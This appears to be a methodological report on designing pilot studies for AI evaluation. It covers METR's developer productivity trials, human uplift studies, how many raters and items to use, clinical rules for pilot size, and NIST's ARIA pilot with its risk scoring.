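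METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the benefit of AI. This assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up, and the 2025 data give that assumption some support. Developers badly misjudged the average effect that year, but their forecasts put the tasks in roughly the right order. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings, a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. The tasks that developers withheld from the follow-up were probably ones where AI would have helped more than usual.

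Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If they gave up on the harder ones, the tasks completed without AI were easier than the full set, which again makes AI look worse than it is. Developers who ran AI agents (programs that carry out a task with little supervision) often worked on something else while they waited, and had difficulty saying how long the first task had taken. Their reported times could be too high or too low, so calling the result a "lower bound" is reasonable but not certain to be right.

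This kind of selection had probably begun before the follow-up. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the 2025 trial describes withholding tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Becker and colleagues had noted that heavy AI users might stay away, although no developer said so during recruitment. After the trial, one developer told them that he or she would be unlikely to join another.

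Some reports of the follow-up exaggerated its recruitment problems, and others exaggerated the strength of its evidence. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reported that METR had been unable to repeat its study because developers refused to participate, although 57 took part and METR thought that selection affected a minority of developers and tasks. Others cited the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost, a claim that the blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrects. The 18% figure would be wrong even if the estimate were sound, because finishing tasks in 18% less time means doing 22% more work per hour.

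### Keeping a control group away from AI

Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), all of whom had run or were running trials of this kind, in fields from biosecurity to education. Researchers in the field call these trials "human uplift studies", although *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" because it implies an improvement. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, as METR's follow-up was starting, and the interviewees described several of the difficulties that METR met.

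Contamination occurs when people in the control group use AI anyway. An interviewee contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients who do not receive the drug probably have no way of getting it, whereas participants in an AI trial usually have AI on their phones. The interviewees suggested lending out restricted laptops, blocking websites, keeping the groups apart, and offering an "amnesty" at the end, when people can admit to breaking the rules without penalty so that the researchers can exclude their data.

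Contamination was a modest problem in METR's 2025 trial. After removing one developer for widespread cheating, Becker and colleagues checked 54 screen recordings of tasks assigned to be done without AI and found AI use in three. If developers use AI in 6% of the control tasks, a true difference of 20% will appear as about 19%. Refusal can do more damage and is harder to detect, because no data exist for tasks that developers never submit. Stricter policing of the control group could even increase refusal by putting off more of the people who rely on AI.

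The interviewees also had trouble deciding what "without AI" should mean. Programmers had code completion long before chatbots, so any measured effect depends on what other tools they have. METR's 2025 rules banned completion by language models but allowed search engines, some of which use AI. As more developers work with agents every day, a trial that takes the agents away compares their normal work with a way of working they have given up.

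O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* calls what happened to the follow-up arguably more revealing than the original result. It shows how attached developers have become to these tools, but it is much weaker evidence about productivity, because people can prefer a tool that slows them down. After the 2025 trial ended, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, although METR had measured a slowdown in most of them.

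### The follow-up rewritten as a pilot report

METR meant to estimate an effect but mostly learned whether its design still worked. Pilot trials are meant to test this, and four items of the CONSORT pilot extension fit the case well.

On recruitment (item 4c), Becker and colleagues report that they found developers for the 2025 trial through their professional networks, online forums and a search for active contributors to popular projects. For the follow-up, METR reported the two groups it recruited and the pay, but not how it approached the 47 newcomers. The wording of the invitation matters more here than in most trials, because an offer of $50 an hour for work "you would do anyway" may attract different people than a warning that half of it must be done without AI.

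Becker and colleagues nearly give the full count of people approached that item 13a requires. They report that 51 developers filled in a survey of interest, METR selected about 20 of them, several dropped out early, and 16 remained in the analysis. For the follow-up, METR reported that refusals had risen, but not how many developers it invited, how many declined, or how many of those gave AI as the reason. Pay had fallen by two thirds at the same time, so readers need those reasons to tell whether developers declined because of AI or because of the lower pay.

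The item counts people, but METR randomised tasks, so it also needs an addition. A full account would include how many tasks each developer had on hand, submitted, received in each condition and finished. The 2025 trial reported the last steps. Developers did not finish seven tasks assigned without AI and six assigned with it, and they deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the tasks proved too hard. Neither trial reported how many of the tasks on hand were submitted, which is the step where the follow-up went wrong.

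Item 19a, on unintended consequences, covers the unfinished tasks and the muddled timing. It would also cover reports from some developers that they now chose different kinds of task to suit the agents, and that the quality of the result, such as the amount of testing, differed between the conditions. Eldridge and colleagues illustrate this item with a back-pain trial whose design changed which patients entered the trial, much as the design of METR's follow-up changed which tasks were included.

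METR did best on item 22a, the implications for the next study. It said plainly that it would not continue with the same design and listed six alternatives. Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, might persuade more people to comply. Giving everyone a fixed task would stop developers from withholding their own, but would lose the realism that distinguished the 2025 trial. Randomising developers instead of tasks would also remove much of the selection of tasks, but METR expects that more people would refuse to take part, since half the participants would lose AI completely, and that statistical power would fall. The other three options do not use a randomised comparison of people: observing how developers use AI, giving them more careful questionnaires, and testing what agents can do alone. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of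 transcripts from coding agents as one such measure.

### Criteria that METR could have set

METR explains in its post why it redesigned the study, but not how bad the refusals had to be before it would act. The traffic-light table below, invented for this report, shows what criteria set in advance might have looked like.

| Feasibility outcome | Go ahead | Change the design | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
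| Invited developers who decline because of the ban on AI | under 10% | 10% to 30% | over 30% |
| Suitable work that developers withhold for that reason | under 10% | 10% to 30% | over 30% |
| Gap in completion rates between tasks with and without AI | under 5 points | 5 to 15 points | over 15 points |
| Tasks without AI on which recordings show AI use | under 10% | 10% to 25% | over 25% |
| Tasks whose reported time is more than 20% off the recording | under 10% | 10% to 25% | over 25% |

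The thresholds for withheld work are based on how much error they would allow. If developers withhold a share *w* of their work, and AI saves *d* percentage points more on that work than on the rest, the trial understates the average saving by *w* × *d*. With a difference of 50 points, as in the example of the ten tasks, withholding 10% of the work makes the estimate 5 points too low, which would be acceptable in a main study. Withholding 30% makes it 15 points too low, which is more than the 12 points of sampling error on either side of METR's estimate for its new developers. The other thresholds are rougher and would need a similar argument.

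The 2025 trial would have done well on the criteria that Becker and colleagues' figures cover. Excluding tasks that developers dropped on purpose, the gap in completion was about two percentage points. AI use in the recordings was 6%, although with only 54 recordings the 95% interval runs from 2% to 15%. The follow-up can't be judged against the criteria because METR's survey measured the share of *developers* who withheld some tasks, which counts someone who held back one task in fifty the same as someone who held back half. A pilot could measure the share of *work* withheld by asking developers for a complete list of upcoming tasks before explaining the rules. Since open-source work is public, it could also compare the tasks submitted with everything the developer did over the same months.

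These criteria also give a reason for the pilot's size, which item 7a requires. If 12 of 60 invited developers declined because of the ban, the interval would run from 12% to 32%, and METR could not tell whether to change the design or abandon it. If 40 of 200 declined, the interval would run from 15% to 26%, which would clearly favor changing the design. The interval's width depends on the number of invitations, which cost far less than paid hours of programming.

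### Whether to publish the estimate

METR's 2025 trial shows why the limit on inference is needed. Its confidence interval implies that a result could reach significance only if tasks took at least 17% longer with AI, or at least 14% less time. If the true slowdown were 8%, a trial of this precision would detect it about one time in six, and the estimate would then be at least twice the true value. The published estimate of 19% is just above the 17% threshold, where an exaggerated estimate would be likely to fall. It may still be right, but it deserves less trust than its frequent repetition suggests.

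*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports on a very small trial. After trying out their protocol on volunteers, the researchers concluded that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make no sense for such studies. They prefer to describe in detail how AI changes what people do, because in their view nobody uses these studies to make a single go or no-go decision.

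That would have been poor advice for METR. The developers' own descriptions of their work were wrong about the most important fact, whether AI saved them time, and METR discovered this only by measuring times and comparing them. The 2025 result was also precise enough to support a strong conclusion, even with only 16 people, that these developers did not get the savings everyone had forecast. Experts had predicted savings of almost 40%, and the interval ran from 2% to 39% *more* time, which is far from that prediction even if the interval should really be a good deal wider. The result is only weak evidence that AI slows developers down by 19%.

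Keeping such results private has drawbacks too. Of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee complained that the summaries AI companies release often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week for the task. METR released the data from both of its trials so others could check the analysis.

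The follow-up needs cautious interpretation because developers' refusals and withheld tasks could have biased its estimates. It had more developers and more than three times as many tasks as the 2025 trial, and the interval for its new recruits is the narrowest of the three, so anyone judging by power alone would trust it more than the earlier trial. For trials of AI assistance, the limit on inference should also apply whenever refusals or withheld tasks could shift the estimate by more than its interval, however large the sample. METR acted much as such a rule would require. It said that the data were unreliable before giving any figures, called the estimates raw results, and described them as very weak evidence about the size of the change. People quoted the 18% regardless, but withholding it would have left them with only the older figure, which METR by then believed to be out of date.

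### A larger trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, avoided most of METR's difficulties, and their trial succeeded as a test of feasibility. They randomised 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They excluded anyone who refused randomisation, and most participants were undergraduates who had no established working methods to give up. Participants worked on site with laptops that blocked AI tools for the control group, and only 4 of the 76 people in that group reported using any for the study. On average, participants attended 37 of 39 sessions over eight weeks.

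The main result was still uninformative. Four of 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, against five of 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had based their sample size on pilot simulations, which suggested success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. The 153 participants would have been more than enough at those rates, but the real tasks proved far harder, and the sample was far too small for the actual rates. Hong and colleagues suggest that such trials may need larger pilots to estimate the control group's success rate.

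Newer models have since replaced all those that participants used in these three trials. Two of the replacements came out during Hong and colleagues' trial, and the team gave everyone in the AI group access to them. As Paskov and colleagues point out, a change that reaches all participants equally can leave the comparison fair, but the result then describes a changing set of tools rather than one model. A clinical team can finish its pilot and then test the same drug in the main trial, whereas an AI team will usually be testing different tools by the time its main trial starts. The pilot's feasibility results can also go out of date. METR's two trials began only about six months apart, but by the second, many developers tried to avoid working without AI, which developers had accepted in the first.

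## Pilot studies with human raters: how many raters and how many items

Hong and colleagues chose the size of their trial from pilot simulations, but the real success rates were a fraction of the simulated ones. Researchers who ask people to judge the output of AI systems can make the same mistake when choosing the number of raters and the number of items. They need enough raters because people apply different standards, and enough items because a model may handle some questions well and others badly. The clinical rules for pilot size deal almost entirely with the number of people.

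### Pilot participants who stayed in the main analysis

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), Hartmann compared people with large language models at deciding whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, one specific person or nobody in particular (as in "any expert worth their salt"). Seventy-three people each labelled 48 of the 174 comments, and the study tested more than 40 combinations of a model and a prompt.

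The pilot group was seven annotators, all local students who had done well in linguistics classes. They worked in an Excel sheet for a flat 30 Swiss francs. All spoke English as a second language, but studies of this kind usually rely on native speakers, so Hartmann then recruited 66 through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. The Prolific annotators used an online survey tool and earned £15 an hour. Hartmann kept the data from six of the seven pilot students in the main analysis, on the grounds that those six had done the same task in the same amount of time.

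That choice decided the first hypothesis, which was that the most accurate annotator would be a model. A pilot student scored highest with 95.7%, just ahead of the model Kimi K3 with 94.5%, so Hartmann rejected the hypothesis. Without the pilot students, the best human would have been a Prolific worker with 89.6%, behind eight of the model configurations, and Hartmann would not have rejected it. Hartmann did check whether the student had been given easy comments, and the best model reached only 89.9% on the same items. But the student rated 48 items, so 95.7% means about two mistakes, with a 95% interval from 86% to 99%.

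The pilot students scored 80.8% on average, and the Prolific workers who claimed expertise in English scored 68.5%. Hartmann suggests that choosing students by their linguistics expertise may have worked better than relying on people's own claims of expertise. That may be right, but the data cannot separate this explanation from others, because the groups also differed in native language, pay and software, and two of the students had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English.

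Hartmann recruited and tested the students as one would for an external pilot, but then pooled their data with the rest as if the pilot had been internal. *A tutorial on pilot studies* recommends that researchers who want to pool pilot and main-study data plan this beforehand and describe it, along with its statistical consequences, in the protocol. Otherwise they can look at the results before deciding whether to pool. For example, a team might run its test both with and without the pilot data and report whichever version is significant. If there is no real difference between the two groups and the pilot was a quarter of the size of the main study, the team will report a difference about 7% of the time instead of 5%.

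That inflation is modest. Pooling does more harm when the pilot participants differ from those in the main study, because a larger sample does not correct for the difference. Pooling is also a problem when the team has used the pilot to rewrite its instructions. The early raters followed different rules from the later ones, and the items that exposed the problems are no longer a fair test of the new instructions.

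A reader therefore needs to know how many of the people analysed came from the pilot, when the team decided to include them, how their recruitment and working conditions differed, whom the team left out and why, and what the main results are without the pilot participants. Hartmann supplies much of this, labels the pilot student as such in the ranking and has published every annotation, so anyone can redo the analysis. But Hartmann's description of the participants omits when the team decided to pool them and what was different for the excluded student. The headcount is also ambiguous, because the 7 pilot students and 66 Prolific workers add up to the 73 people analysed, so the excluded student was either an eighth pilot student or is still counted in the total.

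### Four pilots kept separate

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) describe a cleaner arrangement in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. Participants played a city councillor deciding whether to accept a polluter's settlement offer, and wrote an essay about it using seven documents. They had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot at the start, throughout, near the end or not at all, which made eight conditions.

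Zhi and colleagues ran four pilots before their preregistered main experiment, with 60, 40, 80 and 160 people. In the first, which had no time limit, people took 20 minutes on average, and about a third of their cursor activity was on the chatbot. The team therefore set time limits of 10 and 30 minutes and gave "early" users the chatbot for the first third of the time. The later pilots confirmed that people felt rushed with 10 minutes but not with 30. The main experiment recruited 400 people, of whom the team analysed 393.

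The pilots' role in choosing that number is less clear. Zhi and colleagues attribute it to a power analysis with "pilot and simulated data", for 80% power to detect a medium effect. They may have used the pilots to estimate the spread of the essay scores, which would be sound, or the size of the effect, which would not. With 50 people in each condition, a comparison of two conditions has 80% power to detect a difference of 0.56 standard deviations, before any correction for multiple comparisons, which is close to the conventional medium effect of 0.5. The sample size is therefore reasonable even without the pilots, but Zhi and colleagues could have stated in one more sentence whether the pilots influenced it.

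### Measuring agreement and changing the instructions

Teams that collect ratings usually pilot their instructions as well. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the traditional procedure, in which several annotators label the same documents, and the team measures how well they agree and rewrites the guidelines to remove ambiguities.

The plain percentage of matching labels is a poor measure, because people can agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

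*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Zhi and colleagues had a language model check each essay for a list of valid arguments, and one of them did the same by hand for 100 participants. The two matched on 94.7% of these yes-or-no decisions, but the average kappa was only 0.76. Solving for *p*ₑ gives chance agreement of roughly 78%, presumably because most essays lack most of the listed arguments and "no" is usually a safe answer.

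*How2Everything* (2026) tested how well models write step-by-step instructions, from recipes to legal procedures. Raters compared a model's steps with a reference version and listed every "critical failure", an error that would keep someone from reaching the goal. In early pilots with 300 annotations, agreement was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.273 (as with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Many raters either called every departure from the reference critical or missed obvious failures because the text read smoothly. The researchers revised the training materials, added examples of what did and did not count as critical, screened raters with a short test and kept the three who did best. Those three labelled 200 examples with an alpha of 0.593.

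The team had changed the raters as well as the instructions, so the better instructions may not explain the higher figure. The two figures may also measure different things. The 0.593 measures agreement on whether the instructions contain any critical failure. When the researchers required raters to agree on *where* the first failure occurred, alpha in the final round was 0.307. If the pilot figure used that stricter definition, agreement hardly improved. A report on this kind of pilot should give the same coefficient, calculated in the same way, before and after the change.

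Agreement among three hand-picked raters is also weak evidence that three others would agree. In *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, two annotators labelled pilot sets and revised the guideline until their agreement was stable. On the main data, their weighted kappa was 0.75 for one scale and 0.71 for the other. Two additional annotators then applied the finished guideline to 30 episodes and agreed at 0.9 and 0.78, which is some evidence that the guideline works for people who did not help to develop it. However, a team that repeats its pilot until agreement is stable has not said what result would make it give up, a weakness also seen in progression criteria.

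*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot samples to find gaps in its guidelines, and then had five people label every item. All five chose different labels only about 1% of the time. The researchers take this to mean that the remaining disagreements are genuine and not caused by unclear guidelines. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only 3.8% of the time, and with four labels they never could.

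A pilot with two experts who already share an understanding of the categories cannot test whether newcomers will get it from the instructions. In Hartmann's study, Hartmann and a colleague agreed on the labels for the comments with a kappa of 0.83, which suggested that the categories were sound. But the instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, and many annotators instead followed the general rule that statements about all members of a group are generic. Hartmann concluded that the annotators had a point and revised the categories for future work. Accepting "generic" on the three affected items raises the average of the best human annotators only from 78.5% to 79.7%.

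### Clinical rules for the size of a pilot

The pilot extension calls for a rationale for the number of participants (item 7a) but does not specify a method for choosing it. Published rules give very different numbers because they serve different purposes.

The simplest calculation gives the precision of a rate. If a share *p* of *n* participants drop out, the 95% interval extends about 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) to either side. *Problem-solving therapy for pregnant women experiencing depressive symptoms and intimate partner violence* reports a feasibility trial in rural Ethiopia that was planned with 75 women and an expected drop-out rate of 30%, which gives a margin of 10 percentage points. A margin of 5 points would take about 320 women. This calculation treats the trial as one group, but it had three groups of 25. Within each group the margin is 18 points, so the researchers could easily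 have missed a higher drop-out rate under one treatment than another.

Whitehead, Julious and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial*, had a different purpose in mind. They wanted to estimate the standard deviation of a continuous outcome, such as blood pressure, because the size of the main trial depends on it. If *δ* is the standardised effect (the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation), a trial with equal groups needs

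*n* = 2(*z*₁₋*β* + *z*₁₋*α*/₂)² / *δ*²

people in each. For 90% power and the usual 5% threshold, this comes to about 21/*δ*².

Small pilots give imprecise estimates of the standard deviation. With 10 people per group, the true value could plausibly be 24% lower or 48% higher than the estimate. Because the main trial's size depends on the square of the standard deviation, it could need anything from about 0.6 to 2.2 times the calculated number of people. Careful planners therefore add a margin. One older method uses the upper end of a one-sided 80% interval for the variance, which adds 40% to the main trial after a pilot with 10 people per group, but only 21% after one with 25. A larger pilot can therefore reduce the total number of people needed across both studies. Whitehead and colleagues looked for the pilot size that minimised this total, using a smaller correction, and recommended 75,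 25, 15 and 10 people per group for standardised effects of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

The smallest effects call for the largest pilots because they require very large main trials, where a poor estimate of the standard deviation is most wasteful. Whitehead and colleagues list several rules that ignore this and set one pilot size regardless of the expected effect, including 12 people per group and the total of 70 that Teare, Dimairo and colleagues (2014) derived from simulations in *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*. None of these numbers is meant for estimating recruitment or drop-out. With 10 people per group, the margin of error around a drop-out rate of 30% is 20 percentage points.

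In *Sample size calculations for pilot randomized trials* (2013), Cocks and Torgerson recommend that a pilot have at least 9% of the main trial's sample size. A pilot of that size is just large enough that, if the observed difference is zero, a one-sided 80% confidence interval excludes the effect the main trial is designed to detect. If that effect is *δ* standard deviations, the pilot must satisfy 0.84√(2/*n*) = *δ*, which gives *n* = 1.42/*δ*² per group. A main trial with 80% power needs 15.7/*δ*² per group, so the ratio is 0.09.

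The protocol *Efficacy and experience of system constellations in virtual reality (VR)* uses this rule. The researchers would consider a difference of 0.3 standard deviations worthwhile, which calls for a main trial of about 350 people and a pilot of 32. They say an estimate above zero in a pilot of this size would demonstrate that the main trial is feasible, but an effect on patients is not evidence about recruitment. The pilot is also a weak filter for treatments, because a therapy with no effect would pass half the time and one with the hoped-for effect would fail one time in five. Eldridge and colleagues accurately describe the method as a way of assessing potential effectiveness.

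Lewis, Bromley and colleagues (2021), in *Determining sample size for progression criteria for pragmatic pilot RCTs*, connect the size of a pilot to its traffic-light thresholds. They accept that pilots are too small to test whether a treatment works, but argue that they may be large enough to test feasibility outcomes, where the gap between acceptable and unacceptable is often wide. They test whether the data rule out the red zone.

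In one of their examples, dieticians have to give each child the correct treatment plan. A rate of 50% or lower is red, meaning the main trial is not feasible, and 75% or higher is green, meaning the rate is good enough. The pilot needs 34 children in the treatment group to have a 90% chance of rejecting the red zone when the true rate is 75%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Up to 17 correct plans count as red, 18 to 25 as amber and 26 or more as green. The thresholds for recruitment are closer together, at 20% and 35%, so the pilot has to screen 78 children.

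If the true rate is exactly 75%, the pilot has a 90% chance of ruling out red but only about a 50% chance of ending in the green zone. In another 40% of cases it ends in the upper part of amber, which still calls for minor changes. Lewis and colleagues also base the overall decision on the worst criterion, so each additional criterion makes a clear "go" less likely. Three independent criteria with 90% power each have a 73% chance of all ruling out red, and five with 80% power each have a 33% chance.

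A rating team can use the same arithmetic. If it could work with a pool in which 75% of recruits pass the qualification test, but not with one in which only 50% do, it should test 34 recruits before committing. These recruits have to come from the pool the main study will use. Hartmann's seven local students could not have shown how Prolific workers would perform. Hartmann set aside 23 of the 41 self-described experts, partly because the selection kept only the better half of those who passed an attention check.

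### Why the observed effect is a poor guide

The most common misuse of a pilot is to base the main study's sample size on the difference observed in the pilot. Suppose the observed standardised effect is 0.5 in a pilot with 10 people per group. The standard error is about √(2/10), or 0.45, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.4. By the formula above, the main study needs about 84 people per group if the true effect is 0.5, and 525 if it is 0.2. If the true effect is 0.2, a team that recruits 84 per group has a 25% chance of detecting it.

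*Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations* (2006) predicts that this practice will likely lead researchers to abandon studies worth doing and make the rest too small. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose the true effect is 0.2, which is large enough to matter, and teams go ahead only when a pilot with 10 people per group shows an effect of at least 0.5. Three out of four teams will give up. The rest will have seen an average effect of about 0.77, and a team that plans for 0.77 will recruit 36 people per group, which gives it a 13% chance of detecting the true effect.

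Reviews of real trials fit this pattern. Beets, Weaver and colleagues (2020), in *Identification and evaluation of risk of generalizability biases*, matched 39 pilots of programmes against childhood obesity with the larger trials that followed. They looked for features of the pilots that would be hard to maintain in a larger trial. In 19 pairs, for instance, the people who delivered the pilot programme, often the researchers themselves, were unlike those who would deliver it later. This difference was associated with a drop of 0.33 standard deviations in the effect. Extra staff support and a shorter programme in the pilot were associated with drops of about the same size.

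von Klinggraeff, Pfledderer and colleagues (2024), in *Are the Risk of Generalizability Biases Generalizable?*, repeated the exercise with programmes on smoking, drinking, violence and sexually transmitted infections. Among the 47 pairs they could analyse, the effect fell by an average of 0.38 standard deviations when the pilot had such a feature and the larger trial did not. But it also fell by 0.24 when they found no such feature, and the larger trials in that group kept only a third to a half of the pilot's effect. Differences in delivery therefore cannot be the whole explanation. A pair exists only if somebody ran the larger trial, which is more likely after a pilot with a flattering result, so some of the drop is probably the same selection as in the calculation above.

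These programmes aim to change people's habits, and a preference for one AI model over another may not shrink by as much. But the selection works the same way wherever teams expand only their promising pilots. Rating pilots also have a counterpart to the researcher who delivers the programme: raters whom the team knows personally and trains face to face before it moves on to strangers.

In *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, Sim (2019) explains that a pilot can estimate a standard deviation, which is a fact about the world, but that the effect a trial should be able to detect is a matter of judgement about what would be important. *Pilot Studies*, from the US National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health (NCCIH), similarly suggests asking patients, clinicians and policymakers what difference would matter to them. A company comparing two chatbots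 could ask how much better the new one must be to justify the cost of switching.

### Two samples at once

A drug trial samples patients, but a rating study samples both raters, from the people who might have judged the answers, and items, from the questions the models might have faced. A result can therefore fail to hold up with raters who have different tastes, or with questions that suit the other model. Hartmann acknowledges a version of this problem, which is that most of the tests compared people's and models' overall accuracy without modelling how hard each comment was.

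Suppose *R* raters each score two models on the same *I* items. A strict rater marks both models down and a hard item hurts both, so these influences cancel out of the difference between the models' average scores. Three sources of variation remain. Let *a* be the variance that comes from raters favouring particular models, as when someone who likes long answers prefers the wordier model on every item. Let *b* be the variance that comes from models being better at particular items, and *c* everything left over, including a rater's inconsistency. Then the variance of the difference is

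2(*a*/*R* + *b*/*I* + *c*/(*RI*))

The 2 is there because each model contributes its own share. Of the first two terms, more raters reduce only the first and more items reduce only the second. The table uses *a* = 0.02, *b* = 0.30 and *c* = 0.60, which are invented but plausible values for a five-point scale.

| Raters | Items | Ratings per model | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
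| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.22 | ±0.44 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 0.19 | ±0.37 |
| 5 | 80 | 400 | 0.14 | ±0.27 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.11 | ±0.22 |
| 20, each scoring 50 items | 200 | 1,000 | 0.08 | ±0.15 |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 0.07 | ±0.14 |

With only 20 items, going from 5 raters to 20 barely improves precision. Having 5 raters score 80 items takes the same 400 ratings and improves it more. At 200 items, the number of raters becomes the main limit on precision, because with 5 raters the standard error can never fall below 0.09, however many items the team adds. In the fifth row, each item goes to 5 of the 20 raters, and each rater scores both models on 50 items. This design gets nearly the precision of the last row with a quarter of the ratings.

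An analyst who treated the 1,000 ratings in the fourth row as independent would get a standard error of about 0.04 instead of 0.11 and could easily report a significant difference that five other raters would not reproduce.

Agreement coefficients do not measure any of this directly. A rater who gives every answer one point less than her colleagues lowers measured agreement on the scores but does not affect the comparison of the models. Raters can also agree almost perfectly on 20 items that happen to favour one model. High agreement keeps *a* and *c* small, but only more items can reduce the uncertainty from *b*.

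### What a rating pilot should estimate

If the team has decided what difference matters, it can use the three variances to calculate how large the main study must be. To detect a difference of 0.3 points with 90% power, the standard error has to be 0.3/3.24, or about 0.093. With the values above, 10 raters would need 158 items and 20 raters would need 101. Five raters would need almost 1,500, because their individual preferences alone account for nearly all the permitted error.

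A pilot can estimate the variances from the differences between the two models' scores, one for each rater and item. A two-way analysis of variance of these differences yields a mean square for raters (*M*ᵣ), one for items (*M*ᵢ) and one for the remainder (*M*ₑ), and then

*a* = (*M*ᵣ − *M*ₑ) / 2*I*,  *b* = (*M*ᵢ − *M*ₑ) / 2*R*,  *c* = *M*ₑ / 2

The hardest value to estimate is *a*, which measures how much the raters' preferences vary. In a pilot with 5 raters and 20 items, the estimate would be zero or below about one time in three when the true value is 0.02. A team that took *a* to be zero would conclude that 5 raters and 98 items were enough, and its main study would have about 65% power instead of 90%. With 20 raters on the same 20 items, the chance of an estimate at or below zero falls to about 9%. A pilot may therefore need more raters per item than the main study, because it has to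 estimate *a*. A team that can't recruit that many raters should assume a cautious value of *a* and report that it did so.

Estimating agreement precisely also requires enough items. If two raters match on 85% of 50 yes-or-no items, and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.70 with an interval from about 0.5 to 0.9. With 200 items, the interval is about 0.6 to 0.8. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* reports that a common recommendation for testing a questionnaire's reliability is to have 30 to 50 people fill it in. That figure doesn't tell a team how many AI answers to show its raters, and the guide also says the sample size should depend on the pilot's stated purpose. The team should measure agreement after it has fixed the instructions, on items it didn't use to write them, and preferably with raters who didn't help write them.

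The pilot should also record the share of recruits who prove usable, the time each rating takes, and the share of items that raters cannot judge. These are ordinary feasibility outcomes, and the rules for the precision of a rate and for traffic-light thresholds apply to them unchanged.

The list should not include the difference between the two models. A pilot with 5 raters and 20 items estimates that difference with a margin of error of ±0.44 points, which is wider than the 0.3 points the main study is meant to detect. The variances are safer to carry forward, but not indefinitely. The value of *b* depends on which models the team compares, since two versions of the same system probably succeed and fail on many of the same items, while two unrelated systems may not. If a new model replaces one of the pair before the main study begins, the team should have a few raters score its answers to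 the pilot items and check *b* again.

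## NIST's ARIA pilot: red teaming and field tests of seven AI applications

Unlike raters in a human-rating study, who judge answers to questions that the researchers chose, people who attack or use a chatbot write their own prompts. Each of them therefore runs a slightly different test, and the results depend on the testers as well as the system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, faced this problem in ARIA 0.1, the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), and NIST scheduled the tests for September and October 2024.

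### Three scenarios and three kinds of test

*The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus et al., 2024) sets out three scenarios, each a mild stand-in for a more serious risk. In TV Spoilers, an application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, and the spoilers stood for private or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, it had to respect a user's diet and allergies, which stood for the risk that a system serves some groups worse than others. In Pathfinder, it had to give travel advice without confidently inventing facts.

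Every application had to go through three kinds of test. In model testing, NIST sent it a fixed script of prompts. The Meal Planner script, reprinted in the pilot report's appendices (NIST, 2025), has eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, volunteers from the federal government used it for ordinary purposes. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIST collected impressions from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

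An application violated the rules, or "guardrails", if it released something prohibited or withheld something permitted. For example, revealing a show's ending and refusing to name its theme song both counted as violations.

Seven annotators then read 508 dialogues between testers and applications and made 1,582 annotations. Of these, 964 were about whether a risk had occurred, all made by four of the annotators.

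### From answers to a risk score

NIST combined the annotations and the testers' questionnaires into the Contextual Robustness Index, a score from 0 to 10 in which a higher number means more risk. It calculated the index using a measurement tree, a diagram in which each number summarises the numbers directly below it, down to the individual answers at the bottom.

NIST's workshop slides *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* explain the lowest levels with a small example. Three users answer two questions on a scale from 0 to 4. Their answers to the first are 2, 4 and 3, so the median is 3, or 0.75 of the maximum. Their answers to the second are 0, 0 and 1, so the median is 0. The average of 0.75 and 0 is 0.375, which would be 3.75 on a ten-point scale. The answer of 1 to the second question has no effect on this result.

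In the pilot, NIST averaged the annotators' score and the testers' score within each kind of test, except model testing, which had only annotators. It took the highest of the three results as the overall score.

| Kind of test | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
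| Field use | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

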